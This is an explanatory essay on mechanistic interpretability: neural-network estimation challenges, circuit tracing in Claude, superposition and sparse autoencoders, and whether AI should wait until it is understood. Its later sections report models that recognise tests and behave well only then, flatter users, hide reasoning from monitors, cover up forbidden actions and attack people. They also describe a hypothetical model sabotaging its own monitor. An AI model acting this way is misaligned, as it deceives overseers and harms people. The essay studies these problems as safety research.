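The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, shows how far away that is. It presents tiny trained networks, including some that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 weights and reads two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. Its answer depends on the sign of *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions the answer is always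 right. In the other two, *a*₀ and *a*₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong on about 1 in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or 1 in 13,000. Its measured error rate is very close to this, and confirming it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

The next network has 32 weights and reads three numbers. The researchers used approximate symmetries in it to roughly match sampling, and think they more or less understand it. Another network has 432 weights and reads ten numbers. They know what five of its 16 neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They used the idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they couldn't use what they knew to produce an estimate as good as sampling for the trained network, and would consider such an estimate a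 major breakthrough.

By the usual standards of interpretability, five neurons out of 16 and a working imitation would be a respectable result. Requiring an estimate is useful because it shows how much is still missing. It also suggests that such estimates are unlikely for large language models soon. On language models with one to four layers, Hilton's team found that methods that use a model's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling, but did worse than sampling that concentrates on the inputs most likely to produce those outputs.

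### Beating sampling without insight

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd ran a contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks from their weights. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase, on networks with 32 layers, tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers switched to wider networks with 16 layers to give structural methods a better chance, and entries closed in October.

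One entry to the first phase shows why accuracy alone can't measure understanding. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes running every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs, chosen without reference to the network's weights. Together with faster arithmetic, this gave an error score 4.2 times lower than the reference for random sampling. The method contains no information about any particular network, so using it can't amount to understanding one.

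The organisers can reply that such a method isn't mechanistic, because it treats the inputs it tries as representative. That seems right, but the measure then depends heavily on the word "mechanistic", which is undefined. The measure was supposed to remove the need for judgement, but people still have to judge which methods qualify. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* reserve some prizes for the methods that most improve its researchers' own understanding, and express less interest in "opaque LLM-optimized code".

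### Explanations that nobody can follow

A computer could meet either standard with a proof or explanation that no person can follow. Neyman and colleagues accept this. They describe their aim as "full, algorithmic understanding", and they expect that the explanation of a large network may be as long as its weights and just as incomprehensible to people.

There is a good case for saying that the estimator together with its explanation (S) understands the network (T). The estimator would answer randomly chosen questions about the network at least as well as someone who could only run it, which is the kind of ability the ability account requires. Its answers would also come from a representation of the network's structure, as the internal-model account requires. People who can't follow a specialist's reasoning don't conclude that the specialist lacks understanding, and it is hard to see why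 a program should be judged differently.

If the explanation can be as long as the weights, it need not compress anything, and on Wilkenfeld's account understanding consists of compression. The Alignment Research Center has a stricter test that partly meets this objection. It adds the number of bits of surprising fact an explanation relies on to any surprise that remains, and counts the network as fully understood only if the total is no more than the number of bits that training used to select the weights. The explanation of the 10-weight network relies on about 40 bits, which the researchers think is plausibly low enough. They say they now focus less on this test than on matching sampling.

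A more serious objection is that the people would not understand the network, whatever the program did. They would know that it fails once in a billion inputs, much as the woman with the litmus paper knows that acid turned it red. To find out what would happen if something changed, they would have to run the program again. Someone who wants *people* to know how an AI carries out basic cognitive operations would not accept this as a substitute.

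They would also need a reason to believe the answer, and the two measures differ here. Anyone can have a computer check a proof, even one that nobody can follow, and a bad explanation only weakens the guarantee. The matching sampling principle does not require that the estimator can check its explanation. The researchers plan to rely on the process that writes the explanation, which would record structure as training adds it to the network. They think the finished weights may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does.

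The lack of human understanding matters more for some purposes than for others. Engineers who want to make a known failure rarer could manage with just a trustworthy estimate, adjusting the weights until it falls. The estimate is much less help for discovering what else might go wrong, because it covers only failures that someone has already specified.

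## How much of today's language models has been explained

Nobody can yet prove much about large language models from their structure, so most of what we know about their computation comes from tracing how they produce particular answers. In the best-known attempt, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

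Researchers trained a second network to imitate Claude's neurons using 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often matches something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers then drew a graph for one prompt at a time, showing which features activated which others on the way to the answer and leaving out those that made little difference. Because the graph describes the second network, they tested it by changing features in Claude itself.

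For example, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, the Dallas features activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". So Claude did identify the state as a step towards finding the capital, though the graph also contained a shortcut that skipped this step.

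### Adding 36 and 59

Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum roughly. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path deals only with the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

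The last-digit path works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also have. But people who add on paper carry a 1 to the tens column, and nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying. If Claude's estimate were 88, it would answer 85, the nearest number ending in 5. A pupil who forgets to carry would also answer 85, so a teacher would probably mistake Claude's bad estimate for a failure to carry.

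Asking Claude how it adds doesn't reveal the method it uses. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the sum in that conversation, they found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe addition by imitating the explanations in its training text but learns to add by a different process, so its description may not match its method.

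The same feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also helps with text that doesn't look like arithmetic. It was active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. That year is 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that Claude has a fairly general method for last digits rather than a separate method for each kind of text. The researchers leave open how Claude recognises, in so many kinds of text, that it needs to add.

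### Picking a rhyme before writing the line

The researchers gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of its second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". This suggests that Claude considered possible rhymes in advance, rather than improvising until the last word and then looking for one.

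These features also affected the words in between. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude no longer used "like a" to lead up to the rhyme and instead wrote a line leading to "habit". Adding a feature for "green" made it write a different line that ended in "green", but only when the researchers added the feature at the line break. In a sample of 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with the word whose feature they had added 70% of the time.

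The researchers found features for a planned rhyme word in only about half of the poems they looked at. Claude may not always choose its rhymes in advance, or the imitation network may have no features for some of the words Claude chooses.

### Satisfying accounts of a quarter of the prompts

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and the researchers say even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The result is therefore much weaker than explaining a quarter of the model would be.

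Attention is part of what is missing, because the researchers copied Claude's attention patterns into the imitation network without explaining them. When Claude named the opposite of "small" in French, a crucial step involved changing which words Claude attended to, so the graph couldn't show how that step worked. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that the company doesn't understand how models do most of what they do.

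### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

The researchers built 30 million new parts to explain the network, rather than using its existing neurons, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. A famous example is a neuron in an image network called InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Language models looked even less interpretable. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, recalls two results from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). In one, an Anthropic team rated the interpretability of a small language model's neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. In the other, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

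The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Here is how two neurons could represent three features, if their activations can be negative:

| What the input contains | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Prices | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later neuron can detect cats by multiplying the first activation by 1 and the second by 0, then adding the results. The total is 1 for cats and −0.5 for cars or prices, so replacing negative totals with zero leaves a signal only for cats. The numbers in the other two rows can be used to detect cars and prices in the same way. If cats and cars appear together, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the total for each is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. The taxi network's overlapping patterns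 for intersections are a similar case.

In this example, a researcher can learn little from the first neuron's activation, because it is −0.5 for both cars and prices. The shared value is arbitrary, since the network could have arranged the three features in many other ways that work equally well.

A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can respond to several things even when a network has room for all its features. For instance, two neurons could represent cats as (0.7, 0.7) and cars as (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both cats and cars, although the two features fit in two neurons and don't interfere.

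### Sparse autoencoders and what became of them

If superposition is the problem, one solution is to find the hidden features and study those instead of the neurons. Researchers tried to do this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the activations as

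*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations that represents one feature. In a common version, training makes the following total as small as possible:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first part measures how much the rebuilt activations differ from the originals. The second part penalises active features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For the network with cats, cars and prices, a successful autoencoder would find three patterns, one for each row of the table. The imitation of Claude uses a closely related design.

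Sparse autoencoders found many features that people could name, but they lost a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the real activations at a single layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions usually made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. To study a whole circuit, researchers have to do this at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse, so they may end up with a clear explanation of a much less capable model.

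Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, and by December 2025 it had largely given up ambitious reverse-engineering, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Other researchers still use sparse autoencoders, and the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* called them a valuable tool.

The formula itself is also in doubt. It assumes that features combine by addition and that a larger *f* means more of the same feature. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single pattern that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also found two patterns that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third. Hewitt found these patterns through training, so a model might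 never produce them on its own. He replies that the patterns from sparse autoencoders are no more natural. Many features may still behave as the formula assumes, but researchers can't take this for granted about any particular one.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that describes activations in ordinary words instead of lists of features. One copy of a language model learns to write the descriptions, and another learns to rebuild the activations from them. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't say so. Such descriptions can show what a model represents at some point in its computation, but not how it computed it. The training also rewards descriptions for how well the activations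 can be rebuilt from them, not directly for being true.

### The argument that neurons are readable after all

Cammarata helped establish the case for superposition, so his change of mind in October 2026 attracted a lot of attention. He now thinks that he and others misread the original evidence, and that researchers can study most neurons directly.

Part of his argument is about image networks. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report on the dispute in *MIT Technology Review*, he found that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. An earlier paper of his had described a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later. When he looked again, he found that no later neuron used that combination. He also retrained InceptionV1 with improvements that engineers have since made to such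 networks, and the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car. This is his best evidence against superposition, at least in this family of networks, because superposition predicts that small networks would run out of neurons and have many that respond to unrelated things.

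Some image networks may not be readable neuron by neuron. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image network, patterns spread across many neurons gave more complete explanations than individual neurons did, and people found them easier to understand. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet's design is out of date, as he says of the original InceptionV1.

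He reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Each neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

He argues that many neurons that look like mixtures have simply come to respond to more patterns over time. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary. In *David Africa's Shortform*, a researcher's summary of the essay, Africa (2026) also reports its claim that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of neurons the network already had.

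Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too literally, because it depends on what the auditors count as a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one job or three. He says he would rather not have given a single score, but early readers wanted a rough number.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measures more and relies less on anyone's judgment of what counts as a single job. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them.

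They first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that a neuron matters mainly when it is strongly active. They then traced what activates each neuron and how later parts of the network use its output, and grouped its strong activations by role. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Some were polysemantic, with more than one important role.

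AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested these descriptions in several ways:

- A language model that had read the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Given a new passage, it could estimate the neuron's activation at each word. When the researchers switched off a strongly active neuron and put the estimates in its place, they undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.
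- The descriptions also helped to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion pieces of text.

The first test is fairly easy, since a description that only mentions Colorado is enough to separate a passage about Denver from a random one. The second is much harder. Replacing a language model's neuron with an estimate based on an English sentence works less well than replacing neurons with formulas did in the modular addition network, but until recently it would have been surprising that it worked at all.

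inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on LessWrong, checked the first result on 23 open models. For each model, its authors found how many of the strongest neurons they had to keep for the prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number.

| Family of models | Sizes (number of weights) | Neurons needed for each piece of text | Increase |
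|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse by this measure. It has one expert that processes every piece of text, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model needed at least 12% of its active neurons, compared with the 7.8% Goodfire had kept.

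These numbers show how much there would be to read even if individual neurons are readable, which the post did not test. If all but 3% of the neurons in the largest Gemma model were understood, a full account of how it predicts one piece of a word would still include over 8,000 unexplained neurons.

### What a neuron contributes to the answer

Most descriptions of neurons are about what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what neurons do to a model's output. Shone and Dunlap did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

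Each neuron in a transformer adds *aw* to a running total that later layers take as input, where *a* is the neuron's activation and *w* is a fixed list of numbers. The neuron can therefore move the total only in the direction of *w* or in the opposite direction. Shone and Dunlap translated these contributions into words with the J-lens, which the October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

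One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the model more likely to output "John". It is active when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The lab Transluce generated a description of this neuron from the text that activates it, but the description doesn't mention John.

In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once only about 1% of the time or less. This measure differs from Cammarata's. A neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated situations has one job judged by its output, but arguably two judged by its input. A critic who judges neurons by their inputs could therefore accept the 1% figure and still call many neurons polysemantic.

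Their results on facts matter more for the demand to know how an AI carries out basic cognitive operations, since recalling a fact is one of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. No single neuron stored the fact, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to it, so a person could still interpret the parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found something similar for the question about Dallas. They identified small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by changing those neurons. In a task on matching verbs to their subjects, about 100 neurons were enough to control what the model did.

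*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons that Shone and Dunlap chose by their meaning usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. This is evidence that the neurons' labels are at least roughly right, because a neuron with a wrong label would be unlikely to help.

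### Labels depend on the text people examine

All these descriptions are based on how neurons respond to a particular collection of text, and another collection might suggest different ones. Someone who tested the "John" neuron only on religious texts might reasonably label it "the Gospels". Similarly, a neuron that appears to have one function may have others that the collection doesn't reveal.

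testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another post on LessWrong, considers this the most important question about Goodfire's work. Its author wants to see the descriptions tested on gibberish, on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and on made-up patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. People want to understand AI largely so that they can anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations, and ordinary text contains few of those. The post also suggests a simple test of any explanation, which is whether it helps to predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt.

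Goodfire's agents partly addressed this objection by writing unusual text to activate neurons more strongly. But they chose the text to fit the neuron's description. To find a hidden second function, they would have to look for text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the description.

### 90% of the neurons or 0.01% of the workings

Several researchers thought Cammarata's essay had raised expectations too high. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, and said the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Christopher Potts of Stanford, one of the developers of causal abstraction, described the essay as little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.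 Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's figure isn't strictly a measurement, because there is no agreed unit for how much of a network people have explained. It doesn't conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because Cammarata counts parts that people can label, while Hilton is estimating how much people know about how those parts produce the model's behaviour.

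Suppose a language model could do a million different things. If researchers had correctly labelled 90% of its neurons but traced only 50 of those things from input to output, they would have explained 0.005% of what the model does.

Labels for a model's components don't fully explain how it adds 36 and 59. Someone might know that one component stands for "a sum near 92" and another for "a sum that ends in 5". They would still have to find out that the model uses both for this problem, that no third component overrides them, and what makes the model add. Part of this computation happens in the attention mechanism, which labels for neurons don't cover.

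Potts's criticism still seems too harsh. Readable neurons would let researchers trace circuits in the network itself instead of in an imitation that loses information. Arora and colleagues have already done this for the question about Dallas. If Cammarata is right, other researchers should soon be able to give satisfying accounts of far more than a quarter of the prompts they try, and on much larger models than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Such accounts would be better evidence for his optimism than a higher percentage of labelled neurons.

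The standard that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Deep Blue would require even more, because Deep Blue's engineers knew what the program's numbers would mean before it ran. Someone who met that standard could have predicted that Claude, when writing the couplet about the carrot, would settle on possible rhymes at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues, even with 30 million features to work with, expected Claude to improvise.

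## Whether advanced AI should wait until it is understood

Lindsey and colleagues' wrong guess about how Claude writes couplets did no harm, but a wrong guess about an AI that runs a hospital's computers could do a great deal. Some people conclude that developers should not build or release advanced AI until somebody understands how it works. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Tests cover only some of the situations that a system will meet in use.
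2. A capable system may behave differently in other situations.
3. Only knowledge of how the system works supports reliable predictions about situations that nobody has tested.
4. People can get this knowledge soon enough for the wait to be worthwhile.
5. Therefore developers should wait until people have it.

Few people defend every step of the argument. Amodei comes close to accepting all four premises, but he wants companies to speed up interpretability and doesn't ask for a law making them wait for it. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, want humanity to back off from building such systems, but they don't expect anyone to get the necessary knowledge in time. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, came closest to the conclusion in 2023. He proposed safety evaluations that would require developers to show they understand their models, because a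 model trying to deceive them could behave well whenever they tested it. He did not prescribe a method for gaining that understanding.

The argument for waiting also assumes that a failure could be bad enough to outweigh what people lose in the meantime, such as better medical diagnoses. This assumption is easier to accept for a system that could cause a catastrophe than for one that recommends films.

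### Behaviour that tests missed

In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, encourage impulsive decisions and reinforce negative emotions. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the problem became apparent only from users' reports. A test for flattery would probably have caught it, so the case mainly shows that developers don't always think of the right test. They would need to think of a great many tests. A 2021 Anthropic paper, quoted by testingthewaters, notes that people routinely discover new abilities in large models, some of them harmful, even years after training.

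More tests don't help if the model can detect that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's usual alignment tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

Anthropic's researchers partly fixed this by changing the model's activations. According to Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, they compared the activations for a prompt like "you're in a test" with those for one about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference from the model's activations during the alignment tests, much as the Othello researchers had added a pattern to change a disc. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

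The 8% may not be exactly how often Sonnet would have misbehaved with real users, since changing activations can have side effects. But the original 0% was clearly not safe to rely on. Amodei compares talking to a model to find out whether it is deceptive with asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

### Anaesthetics and surgeons

One objection to waiting is that people already trust many things whose workings they don't understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still don't fully know how these drugs make people unconscious. Regulators approve a drug because trials show that it works and is safe enough, even if nobody can explain how it works. Patients also trust surgeons without knowing anything about the circuits in the surgeons' brains.

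The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks because an AI model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as Sonnet did. A drug acts on people in a trial much as it will act on other patients, which is why the trial is informative.

Surgeons are a better comparison, since people do behave differently when someone is watching. But we have long experience of how people go wrong, and much less of how AI models do. A surgeon who passes an exam usually has related abilities that the exam didn't test, while the models in the Potemkin study could define a concept and then fail to use it. Hospitals also limit how much harm one bad surgeon can do. Millions of people may use the same AI model at once, so a single fault can appear wherever the model is used.

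The objection shows that understanding a mechanism isn't the only basis for trust. It is a good argument for using AI in limited roles, where people can notice and correct failures, but a much weaker one for handing over decisions that nobody can reverse. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says we can't tell which models, if any, we should trust to operate military equipment on their own.

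### Systems that may have no shortcut

Another objection is that knowing how an AI works may not be enough to predict what it will do. *The limited upside of interpretability* bases this on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its future state is to work through every step in between. A falling object is reducible, because the formula in EQUATION, the imaginary program, gives the distance after three seconds without first calculating the distance after one or two. Astronomers can similarly calculate the Earth's position far into the future, but ecologists can't do this for a forest, where thousands of species affect one another.

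The post argues that an advanced AI and its surroundings will probably be more like the forest. If so, running the AI in the exact environment in question is the most efficient way to find out what it will do, even with unlimited data about its circuits. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a related argument in a 2025 article, which called mechanistic interpretability a misguided quest. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubted that anyone could explain an enormous model briefly enough for people to understand.

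The post's main warning is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from the bottom up, which the post says failed because brains are irreducible. This is weak evidence, because the project could have failed for other reasons even if brains were reducible. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it and, according to the post, complained that it was premature and had sidelined the people who study thought and behaviour.

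A commenter replied that safety may not require detailed predictions. Nobody can predict the chess program AlphaZero's exact moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Researchers might likewise find that an AI computes whether it is still in training, and that changing the result makes it start trying to scam people. They could then predict roughly what it would do after release, even if they couldn't predict any particular sentence it would write.

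The post allows for broad predictions but expects them to be limited in scope. Biologists, for instance, can predict that most sexually reproducing species will have about as many sons as daughters, but few of their other predictions are as precise. The post therefore recommends simple plans, such as restricting what an AI is able to do.

Irreducibility also counts against testing. If the only way to predict an AI's behaviour is to run it in the exact environment where people will use it, laboratory tests won't be enough either. So the objection weakens the case for interpretability but gives no reason to release the system. The post's author similarly replied to the commenter that researchers should make experiments on advanced AI less dangerous, as virologists do by using high-security laboratories.

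### Two teams change their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a more practical reason for dropping full reverse-engineering in December 2025. It was disappointed by the progress so far, its own included. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists several obstacles besides superposition:

- The loss of information in sparse autoencoders shows no sign of going away.
- Networks can compensate for the parts that researchers remove.
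- Models now work through long series of steps and use outside tools, so there is far more to explain than one run of the network.
- Networks that researchers design to be readable cost too much to build at the size of the best models.

The team also reports a failed prediction that bears directly on the argument for waiting. It expected detectors built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary detectors, but they mostly did not. In this test, then, a little more understanding mostly didn't help in new situations. A full explanation might still help, since a few readable features fall far short of one.

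Partial knowledge helped with Sonnet 4.5. The researchers understood very little about how the model recognised tests, and the method that worked best needed only one pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken the field years of effort, did no better. Nanda says that pursuing near-complete understanding had been useless for this kind of problem. He may be right, but the researchers only repaired a test. They still had to judge Sonnet by its behaviour in situations they had chosen, and the argument for waiting starts from that fact.

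Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) explains that the team's main aim was once to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models think at several levels of detail.

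Developers are losing the ability to check on models by reading the reasoning they write before they answer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. To find reasoning that such a model doesn't write down, people have to inspect its activations, which is harder than reading text.

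The team also has real incidents to investigate. Lindsey says Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking at the time. Nanda describes a hypothetical case in which a model puts a serious security hole into the code that monitors it. The cause might be sabotage or confusion, and he doubts anyone will respond properly without a rigorous account of which it was.

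### The case for aiming higher

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, still wants to understand networks completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field is finding simpler circuits that match the network more exactly, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. Gao is mainly thinking of debugging. A programmer who can see each step of a program usually finds a fault faster than one who sees only its output.

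Others worry about what researchers lose when they judge all work by immediate results. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that methods that look inside a model then have to compete with methods that don't and that need fewer resources, so research survives by outperforming the alternatives, whether or not it explains anything. It criticises tools that translate activations into ordinary words because people can't trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and because the description may include thoughts the model never had.

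A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine that Newton or Darwin had to explain in advance how their theories would change the world and pursue only plans that would produce results within ten years. The commenter also complains that much of the field no longer tries to solve alignment. Another replies that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, which can greatly reduce the risk from AI without ever "solving" it. A third notes that open-ended curiosity helped create powerful AI.

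The DeepMind team calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't say that others should stop pursuing it. It asks only that people judge the work by whether it helps with real tasks. That seems a fair way to divide researchers' time. But if people want understanding to be a condition for building or releasing AI, small improvements may never meet it, and somebody has to keep working on the harder problem.

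### Whether the knowledge can arrive in time

In 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would work something like an MRI scan for AI and reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

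His two estimates imply that people would have such AI for roughly 3 to 9 years before they had the scan. He suggests that export controls on computer chips could give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, part of which they could use for interpretability. Even by his own figures, that lead would be too short to close the gap. He could reply that interpretability isn't all or nothing, and that every advance makes it easier to find problems. That is a good reason to speed up the research, but also a reason to doubt that any particular level of understanding should decide whether a company goes ahead.

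Anthropic also set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The team's change of aims is consistent with this goal and may even help achieve it, because detecting a problem requires much less than fully explaining the network. People who want full explanations first have more reason to be discouraged. According to Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

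Cammarata is far more hopeful, and says the neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters look about as readable as those in the smaller ones he examined. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the hope of reading a network's weights as people read a computer program, but readable neurons wouldn't remove every obstacle to this. Two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together, because the network has to squeeze many connections into a small space. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused across millions of pieces of text.

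Researchers who want to explain a network's ordinary behaviour can probably ignore a connection between two features that aren't normally active together, but those who want to predict its behaviour in strange situations can't, because an unusual input might activate both features at once. The argument for waiting could therefore depend most on the part of the network that is hardest to interpret.

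### Understanding a dangerous system

Yudkowsky and Soares ask what people would do if they learned to read an AI's thoughts and found that it was planning to deceive them. They could train the AI until they no longer detected such thoughts, but this might only teach it to hide them better. Engineers cannot remove the parts of a model that make it invent facts, and removing the "deceptive parts" would be harder still. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers could leave the job to another AI, since an AI clever enough to read the first one's mind might be dangerous itself.

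The opacity of neural networks is only one reason for their pessimism. When they started working on alignment, they thought people might well learn how intelligence works while building it, and they expected alignment to be difficult even if that happened.

People who want understanding to be a condition can accept nearly all of this if they treat understanding as necessary but not sufficient. A developer that found a dangerous plan would then have failed some further condition. Developers also have an alternative to retraining the AI, which Hubinger described in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a report of the views of a founder of mechanistic interpretability. If an audit shows that an AI has learned to pursue a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, its developers can discard it and train another. Ideally they would audit it throughout training, not just before release.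 According to the report, this works only if the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the auditors' tools.

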